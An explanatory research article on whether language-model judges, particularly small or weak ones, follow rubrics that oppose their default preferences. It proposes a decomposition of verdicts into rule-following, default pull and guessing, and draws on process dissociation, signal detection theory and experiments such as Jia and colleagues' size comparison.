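# Can weaker language-model judges apply rubrics that go against their own preferences?

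## What a counter-default rubric asks of a judge

A language-model judge is a large language model that assesses text, usually answers from another language model. Its prompt contains a question, one or more answers and instructions on what counts as good. It outputs a score or a choice, often with a short explanation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) presented the first systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted an alternative to human ratings, which are slow and expensive, and no simple program can mark a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the tasks in their test set.

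When a rubric rewards something the judge model would ordinarily mark down, the model has to set its own preference aside. It is an open question how well models do this, and whether smaller or less capable ones do it worse.

### How judges work and where their verdicts go

Most judging takes one of two forms. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and grades it. In a typical prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge is told to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The grade is much narrower in *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, where the judge receives one output and one criterion and returns pass or fail. It judges each of the task's other fourteen criteria separately in the same way.

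In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, describes this as the most common format for comparing models and for producing comparative feedback for training. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss subtle differences between two answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes.

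Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias, a tendency to choose the answer in a certain position regardless of its content. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer when it came first, but preferred the other answer when the two were swapped. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Researchers still do this, for instance in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which counts a disagreement between the two runs as a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of position bias, also checks whether the judge gives the same verdict when an identical comparison is repeated, since random variation can look like bias.

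An observer can mistake position bias for a preference that overrides the rubric. A judge that always picks the first answer returns the same verdict under two opposite criteria, and anyone who never swapped the order of the answers might conclude that the judge strongly preferred one of them.

Many verdicts end up in benchmarks. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) describe tests of AI agents in which a judge reads the record of an agent's actions together with a written safety policy and labels the record safe or unsafe. Model rankings and deployment decisions are then based on those labels. Developers also use judges to select highly rated answers for further training, or to choose among candidate answers before the user sees one. Verdicts can also serve as rewards during training, in which case a misapplied rubric changes the trained model itself as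 well as its ranking.

A reward model also evaluates answers. Developers train it on examples of preferred and rejected answers so that it can give new ones a numerical score. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that a prompted judge receives its criteria at the time of use, whereas an ordinary reward model learns them from its training data. A developer with a new standard can therefore rewrite a judge's prompt in minutes, without new data, but this only works if the judge applies the criteria in the prompt.

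### Rubrics and criteria

A rubric is the written instructions on what to reward, and each item in it is a criterion. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. They place rubrics on a scale from one overall judgement, to separate scores for several qualities, to single propositions that are either true of an answer or not.

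*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics at the fine end of that scale. Its annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks for each task before seeing any answers, so that the checks could not favour a particular answer. Some checks cover requirements that the user only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

Some rubrics do not determine which reply is better. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of the question "How can I get to campus?" with four criteria. The reply should name two travel options, mention cost, select one option and stay within twelve words. One reply meets the first two criteria and the other meets the last two. Since the rubric has no weights, it supports neither reply, and a judge that picks a winner without stating a further premise has applied a priority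 of its own. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion". This differs from disobeying a rubric, so a test of obedience has to use rubrics that determine one correct verdict.

### Default preference and counter-default rubric

Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in Fahrenheit and gets two correct replies. One thanks the user for a great question, gives 212 °F, explains that the boiling point drops with altitude, adds a tip about cooking pasta in the mountains and offers further help. The other is just "212 °F."

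Suppose a researcher asks a judge which of two replies is better, without supplying a criterion, and the judge picks the long, warm one. That verdict is the judge's *default preference* on this item. If the researcher then adds the criterion "prefer the fullest answer", the judge should pick the long reply again, and very probably will. But a judge that ignored the criterion would give the same verdict, so the researcher has learned little about whether the judge applied it.

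Now the criterion changes to "prefer the shortest answer that is correct". The terse reply is correct and shorter, so it should win. This criterion is a *counter-default rubric* for this judge and this pair, because the correct verdict under it is the opposite of the judge's default preference. In single-answer scoring, the equivalent would be a criterion that requires a high mark for an answer the judge would score low by default.

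In these definitions, "correct" means correct under the rubric, whether or not the terse reply is otherwise better. Weng and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish their subject from ordinary research on prompt wording, where the phrasing varies but the right answer stays fixed. Changing a judge's rubric can change the right verdict.

Whether a rubric is counter-default depends on the judge and the item as well as the rubric's wording. For a judge that already prefers terse replies, "prefer the fullest answer" would be the counter-default instruction. The same criterion can also oppose a judge's default on one pair and agree with it on the next. For example, a judge that usually prefers longer answers may already favor the shorter one when the longer one contains a serious error.

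Finding a judge's default preference takes some care, because a prompt that looks neutral may not be. The comparison prompt of Zheng and colleagues, which *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reprints, tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Depth and level of detail both favour the long reply about boiling water, so a preference for length under that prompt comes partly from the prompt and partly from the model. Asking only "which reply is better?" isolates the model's own preference more cleanly.

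### Where defaults come from

One likely source of a judge's defaults is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next words in a very large body of human writing. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model with only this training tends to reproduce the patterns in its data. Those patterns presumably include habits of praise and blame, since the web is full of reviews and graded work.

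Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to prefer certain answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne describes in four steps. Human annotators rank possible outputs. Developers combine the rankings where several people have judged the same output, use the result to build a reward model, and then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly more often. The adjusted model's outputs reflect the annotators' combined preferences.

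This procedure trains a model to *write* answers that the crowd likes, which doesn't by itself show that the model will also *judge* by the crowd's taste. Zheng and colleagues thought it would and saw this as an advantage, because RLHF had already brought models such as GPT-4 close enough to human preferences to stand in for human raters. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, see it as a fault, because post-training appears to have instilled aggregated crowd preferences that pull judges away from the criteria in the prompt. They inferred this from how the judges behaved and did not trace any verdict back to training data, but the inference is consistent with what is known about the method.

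The most familiar default is verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues' term for a judge's tendency to favour long answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate than short ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, elaborate formatting and a confident, professional tone can also mislead a judge. Judges can also have defaults in how they interpret rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces the term "default leaning" for the way a judge model reads a written principle when nobody has told it how, for instance broadly or restrictively. The leaning varies with the model and the rule.

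### Why a developer would want one

Some organisations have unusual rules. A help desk, for example, may want one-line replies with no greeting, even if most readers would find them cold. Coyne describes a form of annotation in which annotators extend the designers' judgement to new cases. They answer questions such as "Which best fits company policy?", and the designers may overrule any annotator who gets the policy wrong. A developer who gives a judge such a policy expects it to defer to the developer's judgement in the same way.

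A judge may also have to apply tastes that the majority does not share. Jia and colleagues studied over 10,000 preference judgements that users of the public comparison site LMArena made on creative and everyday requests. Some users wanted long, detailed replies and others wanted short, direct ones. A judge that applies the average taste serves the second group badly, and telling it what they prefer helps only if it can apply that preference.

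A third case is the constitution, a written set of principles for a model's conduct. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) counts two that are official, public and up to date: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A constitution may be stricter or more lenient than a judge's habits. Weng and colleagues write strict and lenient versions of policies, where "any violation" in the strict text becomes "clear and significant violations" in the lenient one. On borderline cases, the counter-default version is the lenient one for a cautious judge and the strict one for a lax judge.

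Developers evidently expect judges to have default preferences that can interfere with applying a rubric. The judge prompt in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) limits the comparison to conformity with a constitution and instructs the judge not to prefer a response for being longer, more fluent or more generally helpful unless the constitution requires it.

### Small judges and weak judges

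"Small" refers to a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. A judge is "weak" if it is less capable than the model it supervises. A model with 7 billion parameters is small by most standards, but it is a weak judge only when the answers come from a more capable model. *J4R* (2025) trains a judge of that size and tests it partly on benchmarks whose answers come from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The same judge would not be weak if it were marking a model with half a billion parameters. Even a very large judge is weak when its developer uses it to supervise a more capable successor.

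Weng and colleagues call their four main judges small and cost-efficient, and chose them because safety checks must run quickly and cheaply at a volume that makes the largest models impractical. Makers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so "small" in such cases mostly describes price and speed.

Comparisons between sizes have a second weakness. Models of different sizes often differ in post-training too, even within one family, because a developer may train the smaller models on outputs of the larger ones and use the full course of reinforcement learning only on the largest. If a 4-billion-parameter model then follows a rubric less well than a 32-billion-parameter one, the cause may be its size or its post-training. Settings also matter, such as whether a judge reasons in writing before its verdict, and Pan and colleagues run some of their judges both ways.

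### Two ways to fail

A judge told to "prefer the shortest answer that is correct" might still pick the long boiling-water reply for one of two reasons. It may have identified the shorter correct reply but followed its default preference anyway, which is a failure of *rule-following*. Or it may have been unable to identify which reply met the criterion, which is a failure of *discrimination*. The second explanation is hard to believe for these two replies, but it would be quite likely if the question were a difficult integral. A judge that cannot check the short solution may fall back on the reply it would have chosen without any criterion.

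A judge that sees the difference but disregards the rule gives the same wrong verdict as one that cannot do the integral. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of replies to people in crisis, describes a similar problem with models that leave out a recommended behaviour: "Omission and inability yield identical output", so only a further measurement on the model itself can separate them. Judges need a similar measurement because the right remedy depends on the cause of the error. Clearer instructions or different training might help a judge that disregards the rule, but they will do little for one that cannot do the integral.

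Larger models should fail less often at discrimination, since they generally know more and can check more. Whether they also fail less often at rule-following is harder to predict. They tend to follow instructions better, but they may also have learned the crowd's taste more thoroughly, which could make it harder to set aside. Some tasks may need little capability. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) holds an exam rubric fixed and varies the judge to find out how much intelligence the marking takes.

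Researchers have no settled name for any of this. Jia and colleagues use the term "internal bias". *Multi-Crit* (2025), which covers judges that handle images as well as text, calls the ability "pluralistic criteria-following". *VisionQ* (2026) uses "criterion sensitivity" for how far a judge's attention and answers change when the criterion does, and treats position bias as a separate property. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues call a judge "criterion-sensitive" if its verdict reverses when the criterion does. Weng and colleagues use "rubric-threshold invariance", which is confusing because their test requires verdicts to change in the right direction when a policy becomes more lenient. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses "semantic faithfulness" and tests it by renumbering a scoring scale while keeping its verbal definitions the same. These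 terms overlap but aren't synonyms. For example, a judge could cope with a renumbered scale and still prefer the long reply about boiling water when the rubric favours the short one.

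## How to tell a judge that ignores the rule from one that cannot judge

A researcher can distinguish a judge that ignores the rule from one that cannot identify which answer meets it by comparing the judge's accuracy on pairs where its default preference favors the correct answer with its accuracy on pairs where it favors the wrong one. This takes many pairs, because the two kinds of judge differ in their pattern of errors, and either kind could produce a single wrong verdict.

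### The basic design

The researcher shows the judge the same pair of answers under three conditions. The first has no criterion and shows the judge's default preference. The second adds a criterion that favours the answer the judge preferred, and the third adds one that favours the other answer, like "fullest" and "shortest" for the boiling-water pair. Since the answers stay the same, a change of verdict must come from the criterion or from chance.

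Running each of the three conditions in both answer orders gives six judgments per pair. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a similar design, in which five judges evaluate every item under three rubrics and in two orders. The rubrics range from a standard one, under which the judge picks the better or correct response, to a strict one, under which it rejects any response with a material error. The three rubrics should favor the same response in most pairs, so the design measures how stable a judge's verdicts are. Replacing the rubrics with no criterion, a criterion that matches the judge's preference, and one that opposes it would make the design measure rule-following.

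Judging each pair in both orders matters because a judge may be choosing by position. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from open-weight models of four families. The judge named a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judges. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p each time, whatever the order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Random noise in how a judge reads the content therefore cannot produce rates this high, which mean that the judge is following position.

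Counting every reversed pair as a tie cancels the position bias, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. For the measures below, it is better to score each order separately as right or wrong and average the two scores. This gives each judge an aligned accuracy, A+, and an opposed accuracy, A−.

### Three shares of the verdicts

Assume that one of three things decides each verdict. With probability r the judge applies the rule and is right. With probability d it follows its default preference, which is right on aligned items and wrong on opposed ones. With probability g it guesses and is right half the time. The three probabilities add up to 1, so

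A+ = r + d + g/2

A− = r + g/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the default pull, d = A+ − A−. Adding the two gives A+ + A− = 2r + d + g. Since r + d + g = 1, this sum equals r + 1, so r = A+ + A− − 1. The remainder is g = 1 − r − d = 2(1 − A+).

That last formula shows why the test should include aligned items, even though a correct verdict on one doesn't prove that the judge read the criterion. On these items, the rule and the judge's default both point to the right answer, so the judge can only go wrong by guessing. Its errors there measure how often it guesses.

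Two invented judges show what the split adds.

| | A+ | A− | Average | r | d | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 95% | 35% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Second judge | 67% | 63% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

Both judges would score 65% on a benchmark with equal numbers of aligned and opposed items, and both apply the rule on 30% of items. But the first judge follows its default preference on 60% of items, while the second has almost no default preference and guesses on two items out of three.

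These estimates need a fair number of items. With 100 independent pairs of each kind, the 95% interval for the first judge's default pull would run from about 0.50 to 0.70. The second judge's interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.17, which includes zero, so we couldn't tell whether that judge had any default pull.

### What the formulas assume

The calculation assumes that the judge guesses equally often on aligned and opposed items. If it guesses more often on opposed items, the formulas overstate both r (rule-following) and d (default pull) for those items by half the difference between the two guessing rates. For example, if a judge guesses on 10% of aligned items and 30% of opposed ones, both estimates will be 0.10 too high.

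The boiling-water criteria could easily cause this. To apply "prefer the fullest answer", the judge only has to assess fullness, whereas "prefer the shortest answer that is correct" also requires it to check correctness. Using the same pairs under both criteria removes differences between the answers, but not between the criteria. A better test also includes pairs on which the judge favours the short reply by default. Each criterion then agrees with the judge's default on some pairs and conflicts with it on others, so the criterion's difficulty affects accuracy in both cases.

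A second assumption is that guesses are right half the time. Scoring both orders makes this assumption hold for position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is right in exactly one of the two orders. Its verdicts then count towards g, which covers all verdicts that don't depend on the answers' content.

The formulas also do not account for a judge that consistently applies the wrong rule. A judge might read "prefer the shortest answer" as a request for the longest, perhaps because of a confusing double negative in the rubric. It would then be wrong more than half the time in both conditions. If A+ is 40% and A− is 30%, r is −0.30, which is impossible for a share of verdicts. A clearly negative r is a sign that the judge has misunderstood the criterion.

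### When somebody else's preference stands in for the default

Researchers often skip the condition without a criterion and use a proxy for the judge's default. They may assume every judge prefers the longer answer, or use the preferences of human raters or another model. The judge's real default will match the proxy on some share q of the items, and the rest will be mislabeled.

On items that the proxy marks as aligned, the default is right only with probability q. On items that it marks as opposed, the default is right with probability 1 − q. The two accuracies become

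A+ = r + dq + g/2

A− = r + d(1 − q) + g/2

and their difference is d(2q − 1) instead of d. Their sum is the same as before, so the estimate of r survives. Take the first invented judge, with its default pull of 0.60, and let the proxy match its default on 80% of items. Its accuracies would be 83% and 47%. The uncorrected formulas would put its default pull at 0.36 and its guessing at 0.34, up from a true 0.10. Dividing 0.36 by 2q − 1, here 0.6, restores the right figure. If the proxy is no better than a coin toss, the difference vanishes however strong the default is.

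This can reverse a comparison between small and large judges. Suppose the proxy comes from a large model and matches a large judge's default on 90% of items but a small judge's on only 70%. A small judge with a default pull of 0.50 would show a gap of 0.20 between its accuracies, and a large judge with a pull of 0.30 would show a gap of 0.24. Ranking the judges by gap would wrongly give the large judge the stronger default pull.

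Even the judge's own verdict without a criterion is only a proxy for its default preference when the researcher collects it once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated comparisons with GPT-4o-mini and found that verdicts flipped at rates from 0% on some knowledge and reasoning questions to 46% on a coding question. For a pair like the coding one, a single run is weak evidence of which answer the judge usually prefers. Using the majority verdict from several runs as the default brings q closer to 1. If the runs split almost evenly, the judge has no clear default, and it makes sense to leave the pair out.

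### Where the method comes from

Psychologists developed this kind of arithmetic to study human memory. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, recounts how Larry Jacoby arrived at the process dissociation procedure, published in 1991. A person who recognises a word from an earlier list may remember encountering it there or may simply find it familiar, and a correct "yes" looks the same in both cases. To separate the two influences, Jacoby measured performance once where they agree and once where they conflict.

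In one of his experiments, people read some words and solved others as anagrams, then heard a second set of words. In the "inclusion" test, they had to answer "old" to any word from either part, so recollection and familiarity both led to the right answer. In the "exclusion" test, they had to answer "old" only to words they had heard. A word they had read still felt familiar, but the right answer was now "new". In a judging test, aligned items correspond to the inclusion test and opposed items to the exclusion test.

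*Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, a study of how people take another's viewpoint, gives the equations. Let C be the probability that the controlled process succeeds and U the probability that the automatic process supplies an answer when control fails. People are then right on consistent trials with probability C + U(1 − C) and wrong on inconsistent trials with probability U(1 − C). Subtracting the second probability from the first gives C. In the notation for judges, this difference is A+ − (1 − A−), which is the formula for r.

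Lundberg, Neel and colleagues (2018) used the procedure with 182 students in *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*. The students saw a Black or a white man's face, then had half a second to classify an object as a gun or a tool. They misidentified tools as guns more often after Black faces, and in the analysis the racial bias appeared only in the automatic component.

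This version has no term for guessing and would give the first invented judge a U of 0.93 and the second a U of 0.53. Tossing a coin would produce a U of 0.5, so the second figure could make guessing look like a substantial automatic influence. The separate g is therefore worth having for weak judges, which may guess a lot.

Critics of process dissociation have mostly attacked its assumption that the two processes are independent. Balota reports that Curran and Hintzman found correlations between estimates of recollection and familiarity. Jacoby and Shrout replied that such correlations arise when researchers average over items or people. The dispute matters less for judges as long as d is only the share of verdicts determined by the judge's default. Averaging that share across items gives the correct overall share even if the judge follows its default most on the items where the rule is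 hardest. Independence would matter if d were meant to measure the strength of the default itself.

The best support for the procedure comes from experiments that change one estimate and leave the other nearly unchanged. A review covered 20 studies that used manipulations such as dividing people's attention, or compared young with older adults. On average, the recollection estimate differed by 0.24 and the familiarity estimate by 0.002. Lindsay and Jacoby got a similar result with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a colour. When the word and ink conflicted on most trials, such as "blue" in red ink, the estimated influence of word reading fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the colour-naming estimate rose only from 0.84 to 0.88.

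The same kind of check would work on judges. Making the two replies closer in length should increase guessing, and a firmer instruction should lead judges to base more verdicts on the rule and fewer on their defaults. If the estimates did not change in these ways, we would have little reason to trust their labels.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, like process dissociation, separates seeing a difference from acting on it. It assumes that evidence varies in strength and that an observer responds whenever the evidence passes a threshold. This threshold is called the *criterion*, c, and is unrelated to the criteria in a rubric. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the observer's evidence separates the cases that call for a response from those that don't. If H is the rate of correct responses, FA the rate of false alarms and z the function that converts a proportion into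 a position on the normal curve, then d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)).

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied this to language models that must decide whether to use a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The two models distinguished examples that needed the tool from those that didn't about equally well, but differed in how readily they called it.

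Signal detection theory gives a different answer from the three shares for the invented judges. Let a "response" be choosing the answer that the judge prefers by default. A response is a hit on aligned items and a false alarm on opposed ones, so the hit rate H is A+ and the false-alarm rate FA is 1 − A−. The first judge has a sensitivity of 1.26 and the second 0.77, although both have an r of 0.30. On this reading, the first judge detects the relevant difference better, but a strong bias towards its default answer (a c of about −1.0) masks that ability.

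Two accuracies aren't enough to distinguish these readings, but varying how much the replies differ in length might be. If the default works like a shifted threshold, a large enough difference in length should overcome it. If the default instead determines the verdict on a fixed share of items, the judge should follow it just as often when one reply is ten times longer. Dong and colleagues built such a graded scale for tool use, where a rule computes how much an action would help. The models they tested responded mostly to whether the action helped and hardly at all to how much, though judges may behave differently.

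In their tests of 44 open models, sensitivity tended to rise with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of the neutral point. If judging works in a similar way, a judge's default pull could depend more on how its developer trained it than on its size. But deciding whether to use a humidifier is very different from comparing two essays, so these results are only a reason to measure discrimination and default pull separately.

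### Why a large default pull is still ambiguous

A high d shows that the default settled many verdicts, but not whether it overrode a rule the judge could have applied or took over because the judge could not apply the rule. *ABrox*, a paper on statistical software, compares two models from psychology that differ on this point. In the process dissociation model, the automatic response matters only if control fails, whereas in the Stroop model, control matters only if there is no automatic influence.

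Both descriptions fit the first invented judge perfectly. If control comes first, the judge applies the rule on 30% of items and mostly falls back on its default on the rest, which suits a judge that usually cannot apply the rule. If the default comes first, it decides 60% of the items straight away and the judge applies the rule on 75% of those that remain, which suits a judge that usually can apply the rule but whose default usually decides first. Choosing between the descriptions requires evidence beyond the two accuracies.

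### Controls

The most direct control is to ask the judge about each property separately, without the rubric, using questions such as "Which reply is shorter?" and "Is this reply correct?" If the judge answers both correctly but still picks the long reply under the rubric, it can detect the difference but is failing to apply the rule. If it answers them incorrectly, it can't reliably tell the replies apart on those properties. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does part of this by giving its judges one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, in which a general impression of an answer colours the rating of each of its qualities. Asking which reply is shorter goes further, because the judge doesn't have to approve of either one.

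A judge may fail because it has misread the rule, especially if the prompt is long or contains double negatives. Asking it which of two very simple made-up answers the rule favours is more informative than asking it to restate the rule, because it could repeat the words without understanding them. If the judge picks the right answer but fails on the real pairs, misreading is an unlikely cause.

For some criteria, such as length or the presence of a forbidden word, a program can work out the correct verdict. Researchers then don't need to rely on human labels, which may themselves reflect a preference for long replies. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, implemented each of their measures of writing both as a program and as a rubric for a language model. They also mixed in questions with known answers, such as how many question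 marks a sentence contains, and rescored any batch in which the model got these wrong. However, a judge may be poor at counting and good at assessing tone, so results on these criteria may not carry over to the ones developers care about.

For those criteria, a planted defect can help. The researcher introduces one flaw into a sound answer, so the correct verdict is known in advance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this with scientific claims. Some edits preserved the meaning, and others made the claim go beyond its evidence, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. Across seven judges, compared at settings that kept each one stable, the verdict stayed the same in 94.5% of the cases where it should have, but changed in only 31.9%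 of the cases where it should have.

Those judges would have looked excellent on stability alone, but a judge that always returned the same verdict would have scored 100%. A judge could satisfy the opposite measure just as easily by changing its verdict after every edit, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting both. Their rubric stayed fixed, so the result concerns the judges' ability to discriminate. Some of a judge's errors under a counter-default rubric may therefore come from poor discrimination rather than disobedience.

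Repeated runs show how much verdicts vary when nothing changes. If 10% of verdicts flip between two identical runs, a 12% change after adding a criterion is little evidence that the criterion had an effect. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* uses a second identical run as its baseline when it tests reversed scoring scales. Researchers also need to count outputs that contain no usable verdict. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in psychological tests adapted for language models, an apparent bias may only reflect how often the model did the task, unless the analysis separates task compliance from the effect of interest.

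Pass-or-fail scoring has no answer order to swap, but a judge may still favour one answer word. Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing the question, so that "Is using the tool a wise choice?" became "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model that is reluctant to use tools should answer "no" to the first wording and "yes" to the second, whereas one that favours the word "no" should give it both times. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four mainly favoured the word "no" and the other twelve were reluctant to use tools.

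The probabilities a judge assigns to each reply give more information than its verdicts alone. A judge might pick the long reply under both criteria, but give it a probability of 95% under "prefer the fullest answer" and 60% under "prefer the shortest". In that case the criterion had an effect, but the judge's default preference for the long reply outweighed it. If the probability were 95% both times, the criterion would have had no effect. Dong and colleagues use the same logic to distinguish a model that ignores the situation from one that says "yes" too readily.

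Researchers can also look for the relevant property in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If a simple classifier can tell from the activations which reply is shorter, the information is present even when the verdict doesn't reflect it. This does not prove that the model uses the information, and changing the activations to see how its behavior changes gives better evidence. Dong and colleagues raised the rate at which a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model called tools from 37% to 55% by adding a direction to its activations. When they trained models to imitate their own altered versions, the threshold for calling tools moved without a significant change in sensitivity. If a similar experiment reduced a judge's default pull without changing its discrimination, that would be strong evidence that the judge could have followed the rule all along. Fine-tuning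 on the criterion can be a similar test.

### Stories and their scrambled copies

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) shows how a control changed what could be concluded from an experiment. The experiment tested whether post-training makes a judge prefer predictable writing. The judges came from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The stages are pretraining, which produces the base model, then supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and direct preference optimization (learning from ranked pairs of answers). OLMo-2 has one further stage of reinforcement learning.

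Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed them two stories, ended the prompt with "The more creative response is Response", and read off the probabilities of A and B as the next word instead of asking for a written verdict. They did this with the stories in both orders and averaged the results. A second version used "better" in place of "creative".

A judge that can't do the task still produces probabilities, and a bias that appears with training could be mistaken for a newly learned skill. So before examining taste, the researchers checked whether each judge could tell a story from a ruined copy. In the main check, the copy had the same words in random order. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story in at least 80% of 60 pairs and the result was statistically distinguishable from chance.

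| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after preference training | 40% | 98% |

Both base models passed whether they were asked which story was better or which was more creative. All five trained judges passed when asked which was better but failed when asked which was more creative. They could evidently tell a story from a jumble, so a general inability to discriminate does not explain their failure on creativity.

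The judges failed in different ways. The three trained OLMo-2 judges and the last Zephyr judge mostly answered "A" whichever story came first, which the three-share model counts as guessing. The fine-tuned Zephyr judge picked the scrambled text 87% of the time and put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so it was not confused about the format. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it took "creative" to mean "unusual". If so, it applied the criterion consistently but misunderstood it. Default pull is a poor explanation for its choices, since the same judge usually chose the intact story as better.

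The researchers also checked whether the prompt format caused the low scores by questioning the two fine-tuned judges in the chat format each had learned in training. Scores stayed low under "creative" (40% for OLMo-2 and 7% for Zephyr) and high under "better" (100% and 88%). A programming error had made the "better" prompt read "The more better response", so the researchers repeated that check with correct grammar, and both judges passed again.

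The evidence is limited to two model families of a single size and ten story prompts. The researchers also chose the word "better" for their official check after "creative" failed in a pilot, but before the main runs. Scrambled text is also an extreme test, and on pairs of real stories the trained judges' answers to the "creative" question did vary with the content.

Passing the check shows only that a judge can recognise a scrambled story, which all seven judges could do. When the alternative was an intact story written for a different prompt, accuracy under "better" was only between 50% and 70% at every stage, including for base models, so none of the judges could reliably tell whether a story answered its prompt. They would therefore have struggled to apply a rubric that rewarded keeping to the prompt, whatever their default preferences were.

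## Experiments that give one judge opposite criteria

Judges more often have to choose between two decent answers, which is harder than telling a story from its scrambled copy. A researcher can test whether a judge follows rules in such cases by writing one set of criteria that favours each answer and giving both sets to the same judge. Jia and colleagues did this with judges of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They were mainly interested in how users' tastes vary, but their results are also the most direct evidence on whether smaller judges have more trouble with rubrics that go against their own preferences.

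### Two sets of criteria for every pair

The pairs come from Jia and colleagues' collection of LMArena comparisons, in which users chose between two models' answers to creative or everyday requests. Two annotators reviewed 50 pairs and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them, so users mostly chose by taste.

GPT-4o then received each request with its two answers, but not the user's choice. It listed the strengths and weaknesses of both answers and proposed some criteria that would make a person prefer answer A and others that would make them prefer answer B. The criteria had to be general, with no details from the answers. Typical criteria were depth, brevity, a playful tone or a step-by-step structure. Each side had between four and five criteria on average.

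Every pair therefore gives two test items with opposite correct verdicts. The aligned set contains the criteria that favour the user's choice, and the opposed set contains those that favour the answer the user rejected. Jia and colleagues reserved 980 pairs from eight topics for a "topic generalization" test and 793 pairs from three groups of criteria for a "criterion generalization" test. The names refer to judges they trained themselves, whose training data excluded these topics and criteria. For an off-the-shelf judge, the tests are just two samples of pairs.

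Each opposed criterion expresses an ordinary preference that favored the losing answer in one particular pair. When Jia and colleagues sorted all the criteria into two clusters by wording, they found almost no relation between the clusters and which answer had won. The adjusted Rand index was 0.001, where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one. A judge that can apply opposed criteria may therefore still fail on a rubric that hardly anyone would endorse.

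### Accuracy by size

The table shows the results for the unseen topics. The last three columns apply the formulas from the previous section to the two accuracies, with the user's choice taken as the judge's default preference. These three columns are not from Jia and colleagues.

| Judge | A+ | A− | r (rule) | d (default) | g (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.3% | 54.7% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
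| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7% | 64.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.1% | 82.6% | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.2% | 79.9% | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

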